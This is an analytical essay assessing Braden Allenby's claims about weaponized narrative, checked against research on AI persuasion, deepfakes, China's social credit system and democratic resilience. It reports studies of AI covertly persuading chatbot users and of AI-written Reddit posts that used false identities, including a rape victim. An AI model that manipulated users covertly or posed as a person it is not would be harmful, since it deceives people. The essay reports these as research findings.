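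AI also changed what people did, which matters because Allenby's scenario is about managing behaviour. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI's effect on opinion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people contacted again after five to ten months.

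These participants had agreed to a conversation with someone who openly argued a case. Allenby imagined an AI that manages people's behaviour without their knowledge, and Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to testing that in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

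The covert chatbot could try to influence users only when the topic came up, which may have been rare for some of them. Even so, the result falls far short of Allenby's description of an AI that knows "exactly which buttons to push". A 1-point shift could still matter in a close vote if one company or government controlled a chatbot that millions of people used.

Secrecy has some value to a persuader. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw the chatbot's purpose and instructions before they talked to it. This reduced its persuasive effect by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 British policy issues in the experiment.

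*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, also describes a covert test on Reddit. Researchers from Zurich posted AI-written arguments on a forum where users invite others to change their minds. Some of the accounts used false identities, including that of a rape victim, and the AI did better than about 98% of human users. Linch still judges that AI is less persuasive in the real world than a typical professional, mainly because its visible effects outside experiments are so small. That seems a fair reading for now, because an attacker would first have to get people into long conversations, and the forum's users had asked for arguments.

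### The forecast about fake media

In 2018 Allenby also predicted that within "a year or two" computer graphics and voice imitation would produce convincing recordings of events that had never happened. He added that, in the near future, most people would be "unable to judge what constitutes reality beyond their immediate environment".

For short video clips, he is now close to right. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, showed viewers silent five-second clips of people speaking in public. Viewers called 52.6% of the AI-generated clips fake, compared with 24% of the real ones, so they did better than guessing but missed nearly half of the fakes. In two other recent collections, mainly of face swaps and talking heads, they caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes. Several automatic detectors performed no better than chance.

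In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), 20 reviewers judged crisis footage. They caught 52.9% of the fakes from closed commercial systems and 40.7% of those from one generator, Seedance 2.0. They also labelled 22.8% of real videos as generated. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found that 87 viewers correctly judged 60% of all clips, but only 43% of those that AI had generated from a text description. For real footage of natural scenery, the figure was about 48%. The paper also cites research in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time.

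Allenby was several years early, since the generators in Shykula and colleagues' study came out between July 2025 and March 2026. He also predicted a much broader failure than these experiments measure. Outside a laboratory, people can ask who posted a video and whether anyone else filmed the event, but they may not be looking for fakes, whereas participants in a study know that some of the clips are fake. The mistakes about real footage fit his argument particularly well, because a politician can dismiss a genuine recording more easily when viewers already doubt what they see.

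### China and the social credit system

Allenby's main example of a government using the whole cognitive ecosystem is China's social credit system, authorised in 2014. In his 2021 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he described it as combining data on each citizen, from jaywalking to unpaid debts, into a single number. He wrote that where the system operated, the score determined whether people could board a train, get a loan or go to college, and what friends they could have.

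Allenby compared social credit with the Stasi, the East German secret police, which needed 90,000 staff and 170,000 informers to watch 16 million people, or one watcher for every 62 citizens. At that ratio, China would need about 23 million watchers. Allenby argued that social credit was far cheaper and possibly more effective, so it could solve the old problem of how a distant government in a large authoritarian state learns of discontent before it becomes dangerous. He gave no figure for its cost, and he said it was not yet clear how competently China would build it.

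However, China has no national score of this kind. The 2014 plan covered trustworthiness in government, business, society and the courts. It led to a loose collection of different agencies' databases and blacklists, many of which deal mainly with companies. The travel bans are real, but the best-known ones come from a court blacklist of people who have not complied with judgments, often by not paying a debt. Some cities ran points schemes. In Rongcheng, in Shandong province, residents started with 1,000 points and could gain or lose them for conduct such as volunteering or traffic offences. In December 2020, a few months before Allenby's essay appeared, the central government told local authorities to base such penalties on law. The detail about dating sites probably comes from Sesame Credit, a private scheme run by an affiliate of Alibaba, whose users could display their scores on a dating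 site.

Much of this is ordinary record-keeping that needs little AI. It looks more like the system Allenby himself describes, in which each participant sees one part, than like a state with a personality profile of every citizen.

Allenby's argument about the cost of watching people is stronger if it rests on AI surveillance, which is largely separate from social credit. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared records of unrest in China with police purchases of facial recognition. Police bought more facial recognition technology after local unrest, and these purchases reduced later protest. But the technology has not made human watchers unnecessary. In Xinjiang, where police use a data platform to flag people for investigation, the authorities also recruited tens of thousands more police. Surveillance can stop people from protesting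 without changing what they believe, so it supports his claim about control but not the last step of his 2018 scenario.

In the 2021 essay, Allenby also argued that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation protects privacy at home but restricts the data available to train Western AI, which gives China a significant advantage. He offered no measurements. The type of data matters, because court blacklists and payment records are of little use for training a language model, which learns mainly from text. Police camera footage is useful for facial recognition, and Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that Chinese firms with access to more government surveillance data later developed more commercial software. The claim is therefore plausible for surveillance technology but much weaker for AI in general. All six of the leading models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested against human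 experts in 2026 came from American companies.

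## Resilience proposals and the objection to treating information as war

Allenby's advice became less specific as his account of the threat grew. In 2017 he proposed measures that a government could have adopted within a year, but by 2021 he was mainly recommending adaptability. Throughout, he wanted what the wider field calls societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand attacks on its information and institutions and keep governing itself.

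### The advice of 2017

In his June white paper, Allenby divided the response into short-, medium- and long-term measures. For the short term he wanted defences against cyberattacks and disinformation, and some means of deterrence. Washington could threaten to subsidise fracking, which would lower world oil prices and hurt Russia. It could support comics in Eastern Europe and the Balkans that ridicule Putin, whose standing depends on his image as a strong man. It could also expose the foreign parties and campaign groups that take Russian money, and identify the domestic movements that foreign bots promote.

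Recent history is evidence against the fracking threat. Oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in January 2016, and Russia's economy shrank in 2015, yet Russia still interfered in the 2016 election. Washington had not tied that fall in price to Russian behaviour, as it would in a deterrent threat. But American drillers would lobby to keep a subsidy whatever Russia did, so Washington could not easily offer to withdraw it. The comics proposal is also flawed, because Allenby wanted them published outside Russia but hoped to damage Putin's image at home.

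Exposing hidden funding is the best of these ideas. In September 2024 the US Justice Department charged two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT with secretly sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that paid popular right-wing commentators for videos. The commentators said they had not known where the money came from, and the company soon closed. The alleged offence was hiding who paid for the videos, so prosecutors did not have to decide whether anything in them was true.

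For the medium term, Allenby advised the United States and Europe to repair the divisions that attackers exploit and to support mainstream journalism. In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he names low economic mobility, racial tension and intolerance of immigrants as problems the country cannot ignore, but he proposes no policy for any of them and does not say who should pay for the journalism.

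Allenby's long-term advice was to understand weaponized narrative, which he expected to take years, as nuclear strategy had, and then to build new institutions and renew America's story about itself. Since he considered national politics "degraded and ineffective", he looked to states, cities and private firms to experiment. This is more a direction than a plan, and his call for a unifying story conflicts with his prediction in the same essay that many competing narratives will become normal at every scale. A national government that wrote such a story and promoted it to its own citizens would also be close to soft authoritarianism, which Allenby defined partly by its reliance on narrative. Leaving the work to cities and states reduces that danger but makes a single shared story less likely.

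### Obstacles, free speech and small fixes

In *The time is out of joint*, the slides that contain his personality-mapping scenario, Allenby (2018) discussed obstacles rather than remedies. The legal divides he had criticised in 2017 had once been strengths, because separating soldiers from civilians protected the country from military adventurism and separating government from business helped it innovate. In his view, checks and balances make government stable but too slow to keep up with technology. He called freedom of speech "obsolete in today's information and communication environment", because its framers designed it for a time when information was scarce and travelled slowly. He also thought that private firms such as Facebook and Google were taking control of political speech without anyone admitting it.

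The only remedy the slides offer is for the country to reinvent itself. They list both political parties among the institutions that are fragile, vulnerable or broken, but Allenby left partisanship out of his explanation for the weak response to Russia in 2016. When a student asked why Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton had not acted, he answered that they had no idea what was coming and would not have known how to intervene. But in 2020 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that the Obama administration had held back partly because of the highly partisan atmosphere. The administration also feared that public warnings would themselves weaken confidence in the election, and faster institutions would not have removed either concern.

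In *Online disinformation and emerging tech* (2019), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Allenby argued that speech in the West now depends more on companies' terms of service and the "foibles" of their chief executives than on courts and constitutions. Someone the platforms ban can still talk but has almost no audience. Later events support his point about executives. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and restored many banned accounts, and Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's American fact-checking programme in January 2025. But courts still limit what a state can order platforms to carry. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to show.

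That ruling points to a gap in the claim that free speech is obsolete. The First Amendment restrains governments, so weakening it would give the state more power over political speech without taking any from the few companies that may already have too much. Allenby never says what should replace it. The 2019 article suggests that a society might organise its pluralism around tribes and their narratives instead of individual citizens, but adds that nobody yet has the skill to do this. It ends with a call for a "more clear-eyed and less emotional response".

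He was equally doubtful about regulation. In an undated post for ASU Law, he called antitrust and constitutional free speech outdated frameworks for managing the cognitive ecosystem. Using them, he argued, was like regulating Standard Oil with rules meant for a local coal supplier. The comparison weakens his argument, because the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911 under the Sherman Act, an antitrust law. He also doubted a Defense Innovation Board principle that technical experts should be able to understand how military AI works, because he thought a system that draws on the whole cognitive ecosystem may act in ways no individual brain could follow.

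Allenby's 2021 essay for *Issues in Science and Technology* repeated that antitrust would not stop social media from fragmenting society. It recommended responding incrementally to immediate problems while making people and institutions more agile. In *You Want the Future?*, an undated essay, he went further and called muddling through "the only ethical process", since nobody understands the present well enough to design the future. This is a reasonable way to act under uncertainty, but it works only if people can tell which steps helped, and Allenby proposes no way to measure that.

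### A reply from Carnegie Mellon

*Cognitive Ecosystems*, a summer 2021 letter in *Issues in Science and Technology*, is the only published reply to Allenby by name considered here. Its writer was a research professor in Carnegie Mellon's Engineering Research Accelerator and its Engineering and Public Policy department, probably Eswaran Subrahmanian, whom the university lists with the same titles.

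The letter accepts that a cognitive ecosystem exists but objects to where its growth is leading. Older systems were mostly local, and so was control over their knowledge and resources. Technology lets them run at a far larger scale, which concentrates power in a party in China and in profit-seeking companies elsewhere. The decline of local newspapers is one example of what communities lose. The letter warns that if Americans cannot shape the system democratically, their country will end up like China, ruled through "unconscious subjugation" instead of fear.

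Both men want local experiments, but Allenby counted private firms among the likely rescuers, while the letter treats the largest of them as part of the danger. It invokes Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice known for his hostility to big business, which suggests more sympathy for antitrust than Allenby had. Their disagreement is partly about the purpose of antitrust. Breaking up a platform might not reduce polarisation, as Allenby argued, but it might still reduce the power over speech that he complained about in 2019. Similar concerns appear in *AI’s Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025), a Journal of Democracy essay that lists concentrated wealth and power among the long-term risks of AI, along with the further weakening of trustworthy sources of information.

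### The securitization objection

Anyone who describes information as a weapon faces a broader objection from securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that measures outside normal politics seem justified. Someone with standing makes a "securitizing move" by declaring that something people value, such as a state or a national identity, faces an existential threat. The move succeeds when the audience accepts the claim and tolerates measures it would otherwise reject, such as secrecy or limits on rights. The threat may or may not be real. The three scholars generally preferred to keep problems in ordinary politics, where people can argue about them.

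Allenby and Garreau made a clear securitizing move in their 2017 article for Defense One, calling weaponized narrative "a deep threat to national security" and warning that societies must adapt "or pass into history". They wanted to protect identity, among other things. Citizens disagree about what their national identity is, so an official who defends it has to choose a version.

Such language is now common. Small Wars Journal's *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (2026) calls cognitive warfare "the fight itself" and says NATO is already in it. Giordano and Schmidle's *Cognitive Warfare and the Brain-as-Battlespace* (2026) describes the human brain as a battlespace. Allenby had earlier written in *You Want the Future?* that "the battleground of modern war is your brain".

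Critics have reason to fear that this language invites control of speech. If beliefs are a battlefield, a government can present censorship as defence, and if free speech is obsolete, as Allenby remarks, there is one less argument against censorship. The language also makes it easier to treat dissent as foreign attack. In 1963 Attorney General Robert Kennedy let the FBI tap Martin Luther King's telephones because of an adviser's alleged communist ties. Allenby's proposal to identify the movements foreign bots promote carries a similar risk. Peterson includes Black Lives Matter among the causes Russia exploited, and an official list of such causes could have discredited a movement Russia did not create.

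Romania shows how this can happen now. In December 2024 its constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the winner, Călin Georgescu, and suspected Russian involvement. The Romanian news site Snoop then reported that tax officials had traced one of the TikTok campaigns that helped him to payments by the National Liberal Party, a mainstream domestic party. This does not rule out Russian involvement, but the court had taken one of the most drastic steps open to it before the public could know how much of the campaign was foreign. *Enhancing Cognitive Security and Societal Resilience to Counter Cognitive Warfare* (2025), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, mentions the annulment in arguing for a response that combines education, technology and regulation.

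Treating information as war can also exaggerate the enemy's power. Eady and colleagues warned that belief in Russia's success in 2016 may itself have damaged trust. A government that describes every rumour as an act of war can damage trust in the same way, which helps the attacker.

Some critics in the security field object on practical grounds. Cole Livieratos, a US Army officer who wrote one of the army's concepts for information operations, predicts in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?* (2026) that the Pentagon's efforts will fail for the same reasons as earlier ones. One is that commanders cannot isolate the effect of a message on an enemy's decision from everything else happening in a war. Another is that the public dislikes information operations. In a February 2002 poll, 74% of Americans disapproved of government disinformation, while only 24%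 in another poll disapproved of strikes on terrorists that were likely to kill civilians. That month the Pentagon shut its new Office of Strategic Influence after an unproven allegation that it would plant false stories abroad. Congress cut the military's information budget by 74% between 2009 and 2015.

Livieratos thinks the work needs a central organisation to protect it. Peterson also wanted to revive a body to manage America's use of information. An article in Small Wars Journal warns against this habit of turning to "centralized, top-down control", which the American system was designed to reject. A contributor to HSToday, a homeland security publication, would keep the military out of domestic influence altogether and have civilian educators teach people how their brains process information.

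### Allenby's answer and "our own uses"

Allenby's white paper answers much of this well. He called it a fallacy to regard the conflict as mainly military, since its tools include leaked emails, broadcasters and stolen personal data. He argued that great empires usually fail because their own institutions and stories have decayed, and attackers then exploit the damage. If so, the most useful defence is better government. Most of that work, such as supporting newspapers or reducing inequality, belongs to ordinary politics and doesn't require emergency powers.

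He also argued that answering Russia in kind would fail. Russians already hear so many false stories that a few more would do little harm, and leaks about their leaders' hidden money would not shock them. By joining in, the United States would help Russia spread cynicism.

This is hard to reconcile with the *Defense One* article, which called on Americans to recognise weaponized narrative, defend against it and "put it to our own uses". One possible explanation is that Allenby opposed copying Russian disinformation but favoured other kinds of narrative attack. The Putin comics would fit, because satire need not be false. But they also meet his definition of weaponized narrative, since they use stories to try to undermine an adversary's leader. The white paper still supported offensive capabilities for deterrence, although it expressed doubt that American security organisations yet knew how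 to use such weapons. The shorter summer essay left out the comics and the fracking subsidy and put more weight on domestic repair. Allenby seems to have moved away from the January slogan without withdrawing it.

His answer therefore defends most of his remedies against the securitization objection. The objection still applies to his language, because a reader who accepts that civilization is under attack and that free speech is obsolete may want stronger measures than better newspapers.

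### Sweden's civilian defence

Sweden has tried much of what Allenby recommended. In January 2022 it set up a Psychological Defence Agency, reviving a Cold War tradition. The civilian agency identifies and counters deceptive influence campaigns by foreign actors, advises other public bodies, and trains officials and journalists. Its remit excludes Swedes' own opinions. The agency is part of "total defence", under which the armed forces, civilian authorities, companies and residents all have duties in a crisis. In 2018 and 2024 the government sent every household a booklet on preparing for crisis or war, which included advice on false information.

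In its first weeks, the agency had to deal with a rumour that Swedish social services were kidnapping Muslim children. Foreign accounts spread the story widely, but some of the parents who protested in Sweden had lost custody of their children and distrusted the authorities. The agency could warn about the foreign accounts, but the parents' complaints needed answers from social services and the courts.

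The agency's effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe how the rumour would have spread without it. But Sweden's arrangements count against Allenby's 2019 claim that whole-of-society conflict favours soft authoritarian governments. A democracy with strong press freedom can coordinate soldiers, civilians and businesses if it agrees the rules in advance. The divides he described come more from American law and habit than from democracy.

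### Teaching people to recognise manipulation

Researchers have measured the effects of education more directly. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues made short videos explaining tricks such as emotional language and false choices. They ran two of them as YouTube advertisements and, within a day, asked some viewers to identify the trick in a sample headline. Among about 22,000 people, viewers answered correctly about 5 percentage points more often than a control group. The method is cheap and reaches people where they already watch videos, but one test question soon afterwards is weak evidence of how they will behave months later.

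Andrew Guess and colleagues (2020) tested tips that Facebook had promoted for spotting false news. The tips improved Americans' ability to tell mainstream headlines from false ones by about 26%, but also slightly lowered their belief in true headlines. In a similar test in India, the tips helped educated people online but not a largely rural sample.

Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of games that teach players to recognise misinformation. They found that players had become more likely to call everything false, but no better at telling true news from false. In Allenby's account, an attacker needs only to create doubt, so this kind of training could help an attacker. A good programme therefore has to teach people what to trust as well as what to doubt.

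### The American closures of 2025

The United States took the opposite course from Sweden. When Allenby and Garreau wrote in *Defense One*, lawmakers were about to authorise $160 million to counter Russian disinformation through what became the State Department's Global Engagement Center. Congress let the centre's authority lapse in December 2024, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its smaller successor in April 2025. He said the office had spent millions of dollars to "actively silence and censor the voices of Americans".

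Officials gave similar reasons for other cuts. In February, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, citing more pressing priorities and the risk of "further weaponization". She also limited criminal cases under the foreign agent laws to conduct resembling traditional espionage, which makes prosecutions over hidden funding less likely. In August, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard said she would cut back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, calling it redundant and saying it had been used to justify suppressing free speech.

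The complaint had some basis. The Global Engagement Center had given $100,000 to the Global Disinformation Index, a British group whose list of the riskiest American news sites for advertisers was mostly conservative. The State Department said the grant paid for work abroad, but the center, which had a foreign remit, had still funded a group that could cost American publishers money. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge because the plaintiffs lacked standing, leaving unsettled whether officials had violated the First Amendment by pressuring platforms.

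But the closures went further than the complaint required. Congress could have barred grants to groups that rate American media and kept the staff who traced foreign money and fake accounts. Now that the government does less of this work, the public depends more on companies to disclose foreign campaigns, as OpenAI did in October 2026. Companies can see only what happens on their own services, and they choose what to publish.
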